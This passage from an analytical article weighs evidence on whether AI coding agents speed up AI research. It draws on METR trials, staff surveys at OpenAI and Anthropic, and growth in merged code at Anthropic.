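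OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. By Greenblatt's rule, losing that much computing power would slow research by about 15%, and losing that many people would slow it by about 25%. If the agents are worth that much, they make research only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical and the rule is rough, but the result is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic, and it suggests that heavy users of AI aren't necessarily getting enormous benefits from it.

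### Trials with and without AI

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 is the best evidence that a rise in code can mean very little. The 16 developers, as Willison described at the time, were experienced people working on their own open-source projects. With AI, they wrote longer changes but took 19% more time to finish their tasks, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result is conclusive on its own.

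The true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI kept dropping out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, so the trial missed those tenfold speed-ups. METR decided that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping and began to redesign the study.

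Neither trial tested 2026 models or people doing AI research. Only surveys cover those. Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at about fourfold in March, and Kwa cites a METR survey in which researchers and engineers reported an average gain of around twofold. After the 2025 trial, it would be rash to take either number literally. Even if everyone estimated their own gain correctly, the company could still speed up by much less, because code that one person finishes sooner may wait longer for someone else's decision.

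In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking people how much faster they finished tasks and how much more useful their work was. The two can differ a lot for barely useful code, such as METR's project diagrams. But Kwa puts a lower limit on the value of such code. Few people get more than a 25-fold speed-up on it. Someone who spends an hour on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks it's worth the hour, so each line should be worth at least 4% of an ordinary one.

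### An early sign or cheap activity?

Merge counts have a big advantage over benchmarks because they are available the same day. If AI is speeding up its own development, the speedup might be visible in code months before it is visible in better models. Merge counts would then be the kind of leading indicator that METR asked Anthropic for.

The timing in 2026 doesn't support this very well. By METR's estimate, progress sped up from about October 2025, but merges grew slowly until late May. Anyone watching merges alone would have noticed the acceleration more than half a year late. Code per person reflected it earlier, having already reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025.

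The number of merges is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because Anthropic's monorepo holds products and internal tools as well as research. Most of the twelvefold rise therefore probably does little to advance research, even where the code is useful for something else.

But AI may still be speeding up research. The trials that found little or no benefit used models from 2025, and METR's estimate is based on the models that the research produced, so padded code can't inflate it. Scion also suggests that the new code isn't mostly trivial. Newman sees it as evidence that AI coding tools can now help build large systems that a company depends on. Its faster checkouts save time on every research job that uses them.

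The models that Anthropic trains in early 2027 will be a better test of whether the summer's surge in code sped up research. If code per person really rose 45-fold and was as valuable as Kwa's formula implies, METR should find these models improving at nearly three times the old rate. If they are still improving at about twice the old rate, most of the extra code contributed little to research.
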